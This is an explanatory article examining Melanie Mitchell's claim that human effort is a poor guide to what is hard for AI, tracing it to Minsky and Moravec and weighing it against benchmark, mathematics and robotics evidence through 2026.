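# Mitchell's fallacy "easy things are easy and hard things are hard" and overoptimism about AI

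## What Mitchell argued and where the idea came from

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, thinks people are overconfident about artificial intelligence (AI) partly because they wrongly assume that tasks easy for people will be easy for AI, and that tasks hard for people will be hard for AI. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she listed this assumption second among four fallacies, under the heading "Easy things are easy and hard things are hard". Her view has an older name, Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec: engineers have found it easier to make machines perform adult reasoning tasks than to give them the perception and movement of a small child.

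Mitchell wrote in mid-2021, after several companies had failed to deliver the self-driving cars they had promised for 2020. She describes how the field swings between "AI springs", with bold promises and heavy funding, and "AI winters" of disappointment. She blames this partly on four mistakes about intelligence, which she says experts make as well as journalists and the public. People mistake success at a single task, such as Deep Blue's at chess or GPT-3's at producing text, for a first step toward general intelligence. (GPT-3 was an early large language model, or LLM, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.) They also judge how hard a task will be for a machine by how hard it is for a person. They describe programs with words such as "learn", "read" and "understand", and then assume the programs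 have the human abilities those words describe. Finally, they assume that intelligence is entirely in the brain, so a computer could have it without a body.

Mitchell had presented the material in a talk that March, with five fallacies. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a workshop report (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), lists the fifth as the idea of a "pure" intelligence, free of the biases and goals of any particular creature. In the paper, she made it part of her discussion of the brain and the body.

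### The second fallacy up close

The workshop report also has the plainest statement of the second fallacy. People assume that what feels difficult or easy to them is objectively so. Calculus then seems to demand intelligence, while riding a bike or getting a joke does not. Anyone who reasons this way should expect computers to struggle with chess and Go but have little trouble with perception and common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, causes and people that humans use without noticing. Millhouse and colleagues record Mitchell's reply that the opposite was true, since computers could beat grandmasters at chess but young children could beat computers at common-sense reasoning.

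In the paper, Mitchell writes that the hardest challenges for machines are things people do without much thought, such as looking at the world and making sense of it, carrying on a conversation, and walking down a crowded sidewalk without bumping into anyone. She writes that solving complex mathematical problems, mastering chess and Go, and translating between hundreds of languages are relatively easier for machines.

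These lists mix somewhat different kinds of tasks. Walking down a sidewalk is a sensorimotor skill, which involves sensing the surroundings and moving the body accordingly. Conversation is a different kind of skill, and the one where chatbots have since made the most obvious difference. "Hard for people" also covers different kinds of difficulty. A chess position is hard because it takes thought, whereas translating between hundreds of languages is hard mainly because nobody has time to learn that many. Anyone who wants to test Mitchell's view has to decide which kind of difficulty to measure.

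It is also a little unclear how strongly Mitchell means to deny the assumption. She might mean that human effort is a poor guide to what is hard for a machine, or that what is easy for people is hard for machines and vice versa. She seems to mean the second, as Moravec did, when she calls the effortless tasks the "hardest" for machines. But she claims less when she writes that machines "often" do better at what people find very hard. Adding two and three is easy for both a child and a pocket calculator, which is consistent with the weaker claim but not with a strict reversal.

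### Minsky's blocks and Moravec's one-year-old

Mitchell takes the phrase "easy things are hard" from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who used it as a section title in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). Minsky was drawing on his experience of building a robot. In the late 1960s, he and his colleague Seymour Papert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to combine a mechanical hand, a television camera and a computer into a machine that could play with children's blocks. It took them and their students several years and hundreds of small programs. Some programs found the edges of the blocks in the camera's picture, and the system also had to recognize its own hand. Vision proved unreliable, so the team added programs that used touch sensors in the fingertips to check that things were where they appeared to be. Other programs planned how to build a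 tower and checked that each step had worked. The team even had to work out how to stop the robot from reusing a block that was already part of the tower. Minsky concluded that many everyday problems are far more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults regard as hard.

Minsky ended the section by explaining why this is surprising: "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." Mitchell quotes the same sentence from a 1980 commentary by Minsky. Elsewhere in the book, he concludes that because we notice the simple mental processes that work badly and overlook the complex ones that work flawlessly, we "cannot trust our offhand judgments" about which of our abilities are simple. This is probably the nearest early source for Mitchell's claim about forecasters, although Minsky was writing about how people judge their own minds and did not mention predictions.

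The paradox takes its name from a comparison in Moravec (1988), *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to get adult-level results from a computer on an intelligence test or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give one a one-year-old's perception and mobility. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gives the history behind the remark. By 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed altogether. Moravec rated this well below a six-month-old's performance.

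His clearest example is chess. Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked, had produced two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top hundred players, but someone had to type in the moves. Roboticists could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces on an ordinary board. He roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

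Moravec attributed the pattern to evolution, since seeing and moving have been evolving for far longer than reasoning. Minsky thought people had failed to notice the pattern because the machinery of perception is hidden from the person who uses it. Moravec added that nobody is impressed by a skill that every human and most animals share. The observation was older than both books. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), Allen Newell, another of the field's pioneers, had already described it as a common belief among AI researchers, and as a myth.

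### Simon, Ng and the game of Go

Mitchell gives three examples to show that researchers make the assumption. The oldest is a remark by Herbert Simon, who worked with Newell on early AI: "Everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level". Simon described 100 milliseconds as the time it takes to recognize your mother. Mitchell takes Simon to mean that researchers can ignore unconscious perception. She sees the same attitude in most of symbolic AI, the early approach in which programs reason by applying explicit rules to symbols, because those programs started from input that people had already converted into symbols.

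Mitchell cites Douglas Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985) for Simon's saying, rather than anything Simon wrote. The saying is also about what is interesting, which is different from what is easy to build. A psychologist could think face recognition is extremely complicated and still prefer to study chess players. The remark fits the habit that Mitchell describes, but only if the reader assumes that what is "uninteresting" is also "easy".

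Andrew Ng comes much closer to saying it outright. He had been the founding lead of Google Brain and was running AI research at the Chinese internet company Baidu when he wrote *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016), an article for business executives. He told them that if a mental task takes a typical person "less than one second of thought", AI can probably automate it "either now or in the near future". His examples were spotting suspicious behavior in security video, deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online. He gave the same rule in a January 2017 interview, according to Fortune (2017). Mitchell thinks Ng repeats Simon's assumption and vastly underestimates how complex unconscious perception and thought are.

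This is the best of the three examples, because Ng infers what a machine can do from how long a person takes. Still, Ng was more careful in the article than that one sentence suggests. He called the claim a "rule of thumb" and set out to "cut through the hype". He tied the rule to one technique, supervised learning, in which a program learns from labeled examples to turn an input into a simple response. He warned that such programs needed enormous amounts of data, up to hundreds of thousands of pictures for a photo tagger, and he saw no clear path to higher levels of intelligence. One could defend his rule without appealing to how easy a task feels, by arguing that quick judgments are the ones that fit the pattern of one input and one response. The rule also covers only mental tasks, not walking or grasping, and Ng did not say that slow tasks would be hard to automate.

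Mitchell uses Go to illustrate the other half of the fallacy, the belief that hard things are hard. In October 2017 the company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go purely by playing against itself and then beat an earlier version, which had defeated a champion, by 100 games to 0. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, presented it as a step toward superhuman performance "in the most challenging domains", and the scientific paper has nearly the same phrase. Mitchell asks, "Challenging for whom?" She points to charades, an example from the psychologist Gary Marcus, as a game that is easy for people but was far beyond any AI in 2021.

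Marcus's point was somewhat different. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) argued that DeepMind's programs owed much of their success to machinery that the programmers had built in for board games, where both players can see everything. Other games call for other abilities, such as forming coalitions in Diplomacy, or acting, language and "theory of mind" (the understanding of what other people think and want) in charades. Marcus did not say that charades is easy for people, and he granted that Go is "genuinely challenging". Mitchell added the contrast between human ease and machine difficulty, which is fair given that children play charades. She also passes over one answer to her question, which is that Go had been challenging for machines too, at least among board games. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but no program beat a world champion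 at Go until AlphaGo did nearly two decades later.

### From introspection to forecasts

AI is harder than people think, Mitchell writes, because "we are largely unconscious of the complexity of our own thought processes". Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. People cannot observe most of the processing by which they see, move and understand.
2. So they underrate how much processing there is.
3. So they underrate the work of building a machine that can do the same things.
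4. So they forecast such machines too early.

Minsky's remarks cover only the first steps of this argument. Step 3 follows only if a machine cannot get the same result in a simpler way. Chess computers do not play the way grandmasters do, and there may be simpler methods for vision or conversation too. The move to step 4 assumes that forecasters base their dates on how hard tasks feel to them. They might instead extrapolate from the speed of computers, or choose dates that will please investors.

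The steps also explain only half of the fallacy. Someone who believes that hard things are hard for machines should expect machines to succeed at chess or mathematics later than they do. That belief leads to overoptimism only when combined with Mitchell's first fallacy. A person who ranks Go among the hardest tasks sees a program win at it and concludes that everything easier must soon follow.

Mitchell's argument contains two claims. The difficulty claim is that human effort is a poor or even reversed guide to what is hard for AI. The diagnosis claim is that forecasters judge difficulty by human effort, and that this is one cause of their overoptimism. Mitchell says only that the four fallacies are "at least in part" the reason. Either claim could be true without the other, and they need different evidence. Testing the difficulty claim requires results from machines on a broad range of tasks,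 preferably tasks that nobody picked to make the point. Mitchell chose her six tasks as illustrations, so the pattern they show may not hold for tasks in general. Testing the diagnosis claim requires dated forecasts, the reasoning behind them, and their outcomes.

Mitchell's examples show prominent researchers making the assumption, or something close to it, but she does not connect any of them to a prediction that missed its date. Simon's remark contains no prediction, Ng's "near future" has no year, and DeepMind was praising a result it already had. Earlier in the paper, Mitchell lists failed forecasts, including one of Simon's, but she does not trace any of them to this kind of misjudgment.

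Moravec knew that things people find easy can be hard for machines, but his predictions about robots were still far too early. In a 1991 essay, he warned that making a machine see, hear or act reliably in the physical world is much harder than "naive intuition" suggests. In the same essay, he expected the first generation of universal robots between about 2000 and 2010, and thought some would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients.

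## Theoretical reasons for and against the claim

Moravec gave the same explanation for his paradox and for his optimism about robots. He held that seeing and moving take an enormous amount of computation, which evolution had built into the brain, and that computers would soon be fast enough to match it.

### Old skills and new ones

Moravec argued that hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, in which animals that saw or moved badly tended to die young, left large parts of the human brain highly efficient at seeing and moving. The kind of reasoning chess requires is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so natural selection has barely begun to improve it. He thought people were rather bad at such reasoning "in an absolute sense" and had never noticed because they had no competition before computers.

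On this account, a machine can match human performance at chess far more easily than at picking up a cup. Arithmetic is the extreme case. Moravec (1999), in *Rise of the Robots*, pointed out that people handle digits as complicated shapes, so they need minutes and billions of neurons for sums that a few hundred suitably wired neurons could do in milliseconds. Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, added that clerical work is tiring mainly because of everything the clerk has to ignore, such as the noise down the hall and the feel of the chair. A mechanical calculator has no such distractions, and a few cogwheels are enough for it to add better than a person.

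A task counts as "hard for machines" when it is hard for them to do as well as people do. Tasks that people find easy tend to be hard for machines partly because people are so good at them, and that part of the pattern would exist even if all the tasks were equally demanding in themselves.

Moravec still expected computers to overcome this difficulty. He estimated how much computing power it would take and when people could afford it. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, whose work he thought a computer could do with 1,000 million instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching all of it would take 10^14 instructions per second. From the falling price of computing, he predicted that home computers would reach that figure before 2030. His 1991 numbers lead to much the same date, since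 computers that were a million times too weak at perception and improved a thousandfold every twenty years would catch up in forty.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the 1970s his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed existing computers were already powerful enough and only some theoretical breakthroughs were needed. Colleagues found Moravec's own estimate, that a trillion operations per second were needed, "horribly pessimistic" by comparison. He was pessimistic about existing computers but optimistic about future ones.

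In his 1998 paper, Moravec compared human skills to a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He described computing power as a flood that had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks "within another half century", or by about 2048. Moravec used the paradox to predict the order in which machines would overtake people, and did not see it as a reason to think they would stop.

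He mainly doubted programs that reason from explicit rules. In 2000 he expected them to lack "comprehensive verbal common sense" for decades, and he saw more promise in robots that would acquire perception first and reasoning last, as animals did. LLMs instead learned from text, without a body or hand-written rules.

### What the genome can hold

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience of the world. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, explains why this cannot be literally true.

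The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Recording the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Erdil puts its size at 400 megabytes, but each pair is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits, which makes the correct figure about 750 megabytes. Even then, the connection strengths would need more than 100,000 times as much space as the genome has, so evolution cannot literally have stored what a person knows about cups and staircases. It can only have shaped the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest.

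Moravec himself had recognized this by 1998. He noted that an insect's genome is large enough to specify the wiring of its 100,000 neurons, but that the few billion bits in a human genome are far too few to specify the wiring of 100 billion neurons.

Erdil then estimates how much computation this lifetime of learning involves. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and he counts each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation, so the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so training a human brain to the age of 30 takes 10^23 to 10^25 operations. Erdil estimates that the leading AI systems of 2024 had already used more computation than that, and much more data. They were still worse than people at many things, so he infers that the brain has better learning algorithms, at least for some tasks.

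Moravec's estimate of 10^14 is at the bottom of Erdil's range, and Erdil compares the whole range to one H100, a chip that AI companies buy by the thousand. If these estimates are anywhere near right, the hardware Moravec was waiting for now exists, and machines' remaining weaknesses at perception and movement are mostly due to something other than hardware.

Erdil also thinks that age alone does not make a skill hard to copy. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He thinks that getting better at the skill must also have given an animal a large advantage. Communicating well, unlike seeing well, is of little use to an animal whose neighbors cannot do it. This explanation works for the cases he discusses, but one step is partly circular. Erdil assumes that long selection leads to much better designs, and part of his evidence is that AI does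 poorly at the tasks in question, which is the fact he set out to explain. He grants that the evidence is not decisive.

Erdil's account of why people misjudge difficulty is more original. Strong natural selection leaves little variation between people, so nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbor's, whereas one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. He suggests that people call a task hard when the best performers are far ahead of the typical one, and easy when everyone does it about equally well. Chess therefore seems harder than talking, and talking harder than controlling one's muscles, but the order is reversed for machines.

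Minsky had a different explanation, that people overlook the complexity of whatever their minds do unconsciously. His explanation and Erdil's have different implications for professional tennis. A player returns a serve using perception and movement that she cannot observe in any detail, so tennis should seem easy if Minsky is right. But people consider it hard, presumably because most of them are so much worse at it than professionals. That favors Erdil's explanation, although much of the gap in skill comes from practice, and his rule is meant for people with equal training.

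### Evolution or data

Erdil also expects AI to do well earlier where it can learn from far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime. Taken further, this becomes a rival explanation that does not need evolution. Language models can learn from the enormous amount of text people have written, but there is no comparable record of what people's fingers do when they tie a shoelace. Programs that play Go can make their own data by playing against themselves. In a 2021 online discussion of Mitchell's paper, the AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly said that people underestimate the gap between tasks with "near-infinite data", such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little.

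The history of computer vision helps distinguish the two explanations. Machines' ability to recognize objects in photographs improved sharply around 2012, about a decade before fluent chatbots became widespread. If evolutionary age determined how hard a skill is for machines, they should have mastered language first, because sight is much older. The actual order is less surprising if data matters most, since the internet was full of photographs that people could label. But recognizing objects is only part of seeing, so the evolutionary account may still hold for the rest.

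Data doesn't explain everything either. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion because it had the complete rules and could examine 200 million positions a second, not because it had learned from a huge collection of examples. A shortage of data also doesn't explain why a small child needs so little of it. Erdil's proposal that the brain has better algorithms is meant to explain that. The two accounts fit together reasonably well if the brain learns old skills from few examples and a machine can make up for its worse algorithms wherever examples are plentiful. But they have different implications for how long the pattern will last. If data is the main obstacle, a company can pay people to record millions of grasps, and robots should then improve quickly.

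### Which tasks get counted

All these explanations assume that there is a pattern to explain. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, doubts this. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it describes what AI researchers find interesting rather than what is hard for machines.

A proper test of the claim would take a sample of tasks and rate how hard each one is for people and for AI. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is. Programmers deal with these every day and nobody writes about them. Many others are hard for both, such as picking hit songs, predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers mostly leave those alone because they make no progress. They instead discuss tasks like soccer, which is easy for people but hard for robots,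 and web search, which is the reverse. Anyone who looks only at tasks like the last two will see a strong negative relationship between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI because of this selection effect, whatever is true of tasks in general.

To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each of the four combinations, and researchers discuss all the mismatched tasks but only a tenth of the others.

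| Kind of task | All tasks | Tasks researchers discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people, easy for AI | 100 | 10 |
| Easy for people, hard for AI | 100 | 100 |
| Hard for people, easy for AI | 100 | 100 |
| Hard for people, hard for AI | 100 | 10 |
| Correlation | 0 | −0.82 |

In a table this symmetrical, the correlation is the share of tasks on which people and AI match, minus the share on which they differ. Across all 400 tasks, the correlation is 200/400 − 200/400, or 0. Across the 220 tasks researchers discuss, it is 20/220 − 200/220, or about −0.82.

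The true correlation might even be positive. Erdil thinks it is, because he believes brains and artificial neural networks work in fundamentally similar ways and natural selection has merely obscured the resemblance. If there were 200 tasks in each matching group and 50 in each mismatched one, the correlation would be 0.6, and human effort would be a fairly good guide to what AI can do. But if researchers again ignored nine-tenths of the matching tasks, they would see a correlation of about −0.43 and conclude the opposite.

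Selective examples can make mismatches between human and machine difficulty look more common than they are, but the mismatches are real. Soccer is easier for children than for robots, and a forecaster who assumes that anything a child can do must be simple to build will sometimes be badly wrong. Narayanan's objection therefore weakens the strong form of the difficulty claim, that what is hard for humans is easy for machines and vice versa, much more than the weak form, that human effort is a poor guide to machine difficulty. Even the weak form depends on how often the two kinds of difficulty match, which nobody knows. There is no natural list of all tasks to sample from, so the best available substitute is probably a list drawn up for another purpose, such as the duties in job descriptions.

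Narayanan also says that the paradox cannot predict which problems will stay hard, and cites computer vision as an example. Researchers used to call it a hard problem, but stopped after the breakthrough. He notes that the main ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s, but graphics chips had to become fast enough to run them. Moravec's theory would lead one to expect this delay, though Narayanan counts it against him. Moravec's mistake was about the method, since his 1991 essay listed neural nets among the "well publicized fads" of the previous decade.

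### Mathematics as a test case

Narayanan also disputes the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines. The programs that impressed Moravec worked in small, closed worlds with fixed rules, such as chess or stacking blocks. Narayanan argues that reasoning about law or science requires common sense, which the paradox counts among the hard things. It may also require what he calls verifiers. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once whether it won, but nothing can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. In January 2026 he judged that AI was still far from replacing human experts in open-ended fields, including scientific research.

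In 2021, Ngo agreed that the paradox was important but said that it "cuts the other way" too. If chess and Go turned out to be easy, people should be open to the possibility that mathematics and physics are easy too. Bill Benzon replied in 2022 that the comparison fails because chess and Go are finite games, with a fixed board and a limited number of moves at each turn, while mathematics and physics are "radically open-ended and unbounded".

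A result in mathematics has since tested the claim. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The problem had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The system's agents needed about 88 hours, according to a company statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). They took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

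On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers confirmed within a day that it proves the right statement, and how they ran it through several independently written checkers.

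Ngo was therefore right about mathematics. Benzon was right that mathematics is not a finite game, but that did not stop AI from succeeding at it. One could object that Alpöge guided Claude for months, as *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports. But human guidance explains much less of the hundreds of results on open problems that OpenAI published in October. Most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

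Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems in that release, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely, and only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a program might find by searching through cases much as it searches through chess moves. The total also illustrates Narayanan's selection effect, because the solved problems made the news, while more than 3,600 others produced no published result and so remained hard for both people and the model.

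This evidence supports Narayanan's point about verifiers fairly well. Mathematics is open-ended, but a computer can check a proof, which makes mathematics more like chess than law is. The support is imperfect because only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, so the model could often produce a long argument without a full formal check at the end. Automatic checking may still have mattered earlier, in training. His point about common sense is less well supported, since either research mathematics needs little of it or the models have enough.

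Some philosophers and mathematicians reply that AI has done only part of a mathematician's job. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that a proof should also let people understand why a theorem is true, and that mathematicians invent concepts and choose questions as well as answer them. The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) says in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that the goal is understanding, and that the Riemann proof offers little of it so far. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how well people had digested them and put the Riemann proof last. These are fair descriptions of the work that remains. No program can check that work automatically, which again is what Narayanan would predict. But proving famous theorems is about as hard as human thinking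 gets, and it was not correspondingly hard for AI.

It is unclear how far this generalizes. Navier–Stokes was a mathematical question about the equations of physics, but physics itself often needs experiments, which take time and equipment. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that models which prove the hardest theorems will still struggle to plan a wedding.

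At least one guess about mathematics was too pessimistic about AI, as one would expect from somebody who judges difficulty by human effort. Not long before Alpöge's announcement, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

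## Tests of language models, vision models and robots

Machines can now do all three tasks that Mitchell called relatively easy for them: hard mathematics, chess and Go, and translation. Progress on the three she called hardest has been uneven. Conversation became routine for machines once LLM chatbots spread, starting about a year and a half after her paper. Models make sense of many scenes well and of others badly. Walking down a crowded sidewalk is still hard for robots. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) says the unsolved problems of robot vision include working out where it is safe to step and how to avoid knocking things over.

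Conversation is easy for people and has become easy for machines, which counts against the strict claim that what is easy for people is hard for machines and vice versa. This holds even if chatbots converse without understanding, because Mitchell listed things that were hard for machines to do. Anyone who used her list in 2021 to predict that machines would master conversation and walking at the same time would have been wrong. Of the tasks on her "hardest" list, conversation has by far the most training data.

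### What small children know

Six tasks that Mitchell chose herself are limited evidence. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, which is also the one closest to Moravec's comparison with a small child. The researchers wrote CoreCognition, a set of 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, and gave it to 230 multimodal models (language models that also take images or video as input). In one type of question, a video shows someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and shuffling the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is.

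The questions cover 12 abilities, which Li and colleagues sorted by when children acquire them, following the psychologist Jean Piaget. The table compares people with OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024 that had the best average score.

| Ability | Stage | People | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling where one object ends and another begins | Early | 86% | 79% |
| Knowing that objects stay whole as they move | Early | 79% | 64% |
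| Object permanence (hidden things still exist) | Early | 88% | 57% |
| Spatial layout | Early | 76% | 61% |
| Knowing that a change in appearance need not be a real change | Early | 91% | 88% |
| Intuitive physics | Middle | 92% | 75% |
| Perspective-taking (what someone else can see) | Middle | 92% | 55% |
| Conservation (pouring water does not change its amount) | Middle | 89% | 78% |
| Sorting things into classes and subclasses | Middle | 72% | 75% |
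| Understanding what others want | Late | 82% | 88% |
| Mechanical reasoning | Late | 88% | 85% |
| Tool use | Late | 92% | 98% |

On average, o1 scored about 14 points below people on the early abilities and 15 below on the middle ones, but 3 points above them on the late ones. This is much what Moravec would have expected. The people were adults, and they scored about equally well on all three groups. Across the 12 abilities, the correlation between their scores and o1's is weakly positive, at about 0.2, which is hard to tell apart from zero with so few abilities and such similar human scores. The results therefore do not show that o1 did best where people did worst. Adult scores were a poor guide to o1's performance, and the age at which children learn an ability was a better one.

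Even that pattern did not hold for every model. Alibaba's open model QVQ-72B scored 83% on perspective-taking but only 31% on understanding what others want, and several other models in the same table had a similar gap. A single law about early and late abilities would not produce such different results, so the pattern probably depends partly on how each company trained its model.

Li and colleagues also found that on seven of the nine early and middle abilities, scores rose significantly less with model size than on the late abilities, and that larger models did worse on perspective-taking. In another experiment, they altered the pictures for 45 questions so that the opposite answer became correct. Almost no model did equally well on both versions, and some of the largest did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered ones. Those models had apparently learned which answer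 usually goes with a familiar kind of picture.

Li and colleagues conclude that making models bigger is not enough to give them these abilities. That may be true, but companies also change the training data and methods, and newer models have replaced all of those in the study. Describing the relevant concept in the prompt raised accuracy by over 6%, which suggests that some of the knowledge was there but unused.

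### Easy questions, sixteen times over

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 18 current models on 544 prompts that most people can answer. One prompt shows several coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently.

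The second figure looks worse than it is because the standard is strict. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, or 16 correct answers in all (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all four prompts in a family right on a single pass is 0.97^4, or about 88.5%. Its chance of getting all 16 answers right is 0.97^16, or about 61%. The top five did far better than 61%, so their errors were not independent. They tended to fail the same prompts repeatedly and get the rest right every time. Their average of 86% is close to the 88.5% expected if a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. Most of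 the drop from 97% to 86% therefore comes from a small error rate accumulating over four prompts.

Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the best models' scores. A person with that accuracy who always repeated the same answers, and whose errors were independent across the four variations, would pass only about 68% of families. Some raters may have been careless, but the 85.8% doesn't show that the best models are worse than people at easy questions in general, and the single-attempt scores suggest the opposite.

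This is more impressive given how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, in May or June 2026, and if a failure would look absurd to a reader. This selection effect was deliberate and suited their purpose of finding weak spots, but it means the scores probably understate how well models do on easy questions in general.

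Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that 316 of the prompts, or 58%, include an image. Yet errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in another 23%. Giving a model more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. A model that has misread a picture gains little from thinking longer about it, even when the task is one that a person can do almost without thinking, such as counting mugs.

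*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a second test from the same month, points to the same weakness. It contains 2,876 questions about images, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. The best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of them, even though one right answer in three tries was enough. Because Su and colleagues had removed questions that were too easy for models, the low totals are weak evidence of how often models fail at ordinary seeing. The differences between types of question are more informative. GPT-6 Astra solved 83.4% of the questions about telling similar things apart but only 27.5% of the counting questions, and no model did better at counting.

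### Where human effort is a good guide

The best evidence against the difficulty claim comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. If human effort were unrelated to difficulty for AI, models would fail short tasks as often as long ones, and this measure would be useless.

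Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty did rise with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person five hours were much harder for AI than those that take 30 minutes.

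METR's newest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Such figures depend on rough measures of how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that counting people's failed attempts would raise the task lengths by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more certain than the exact lengths.

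Long tasks may be harder for AI just because they offer more chances to go wrong. A model with a 90% chance of getting through each hour without a fatal mistake would finish an eight-hour task only 43% of the time, even if no hour was harder than another. The time a task takes a person would then predict whether AI fails at it, without measuring how much thought the task requires. This hardly matters for forecasting, because the prediction is right either way.

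Someone who knows that a model can do an hour's programming can reasonably guess that a day's programming will come later, but cannot infer that the model can do anything else that takes a person an hour. METR's newer tasks illustrate this even within research on AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The effort a task takes people seems to predict how hard it is for models fairly well among tasks of one kind, but badly across different kinds. Mitchell's examples all compare different kinds of task, such as chess and walking, so METR's results limit her claim more than they refute it.

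### Socks, keys and peanut butter

The gap between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines is widest in physical work. In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist at Robust AI, filmed himself doing 15 household tasks and challenged robots to do the same. He thought people wanted robots that would do laundry and cook, while most competitions had robots dancing or playing sports. His "Humanoid Olympic Games" had five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. The tasks included opening doors, turning a sock inside out, using a key and spreading peanut butter.

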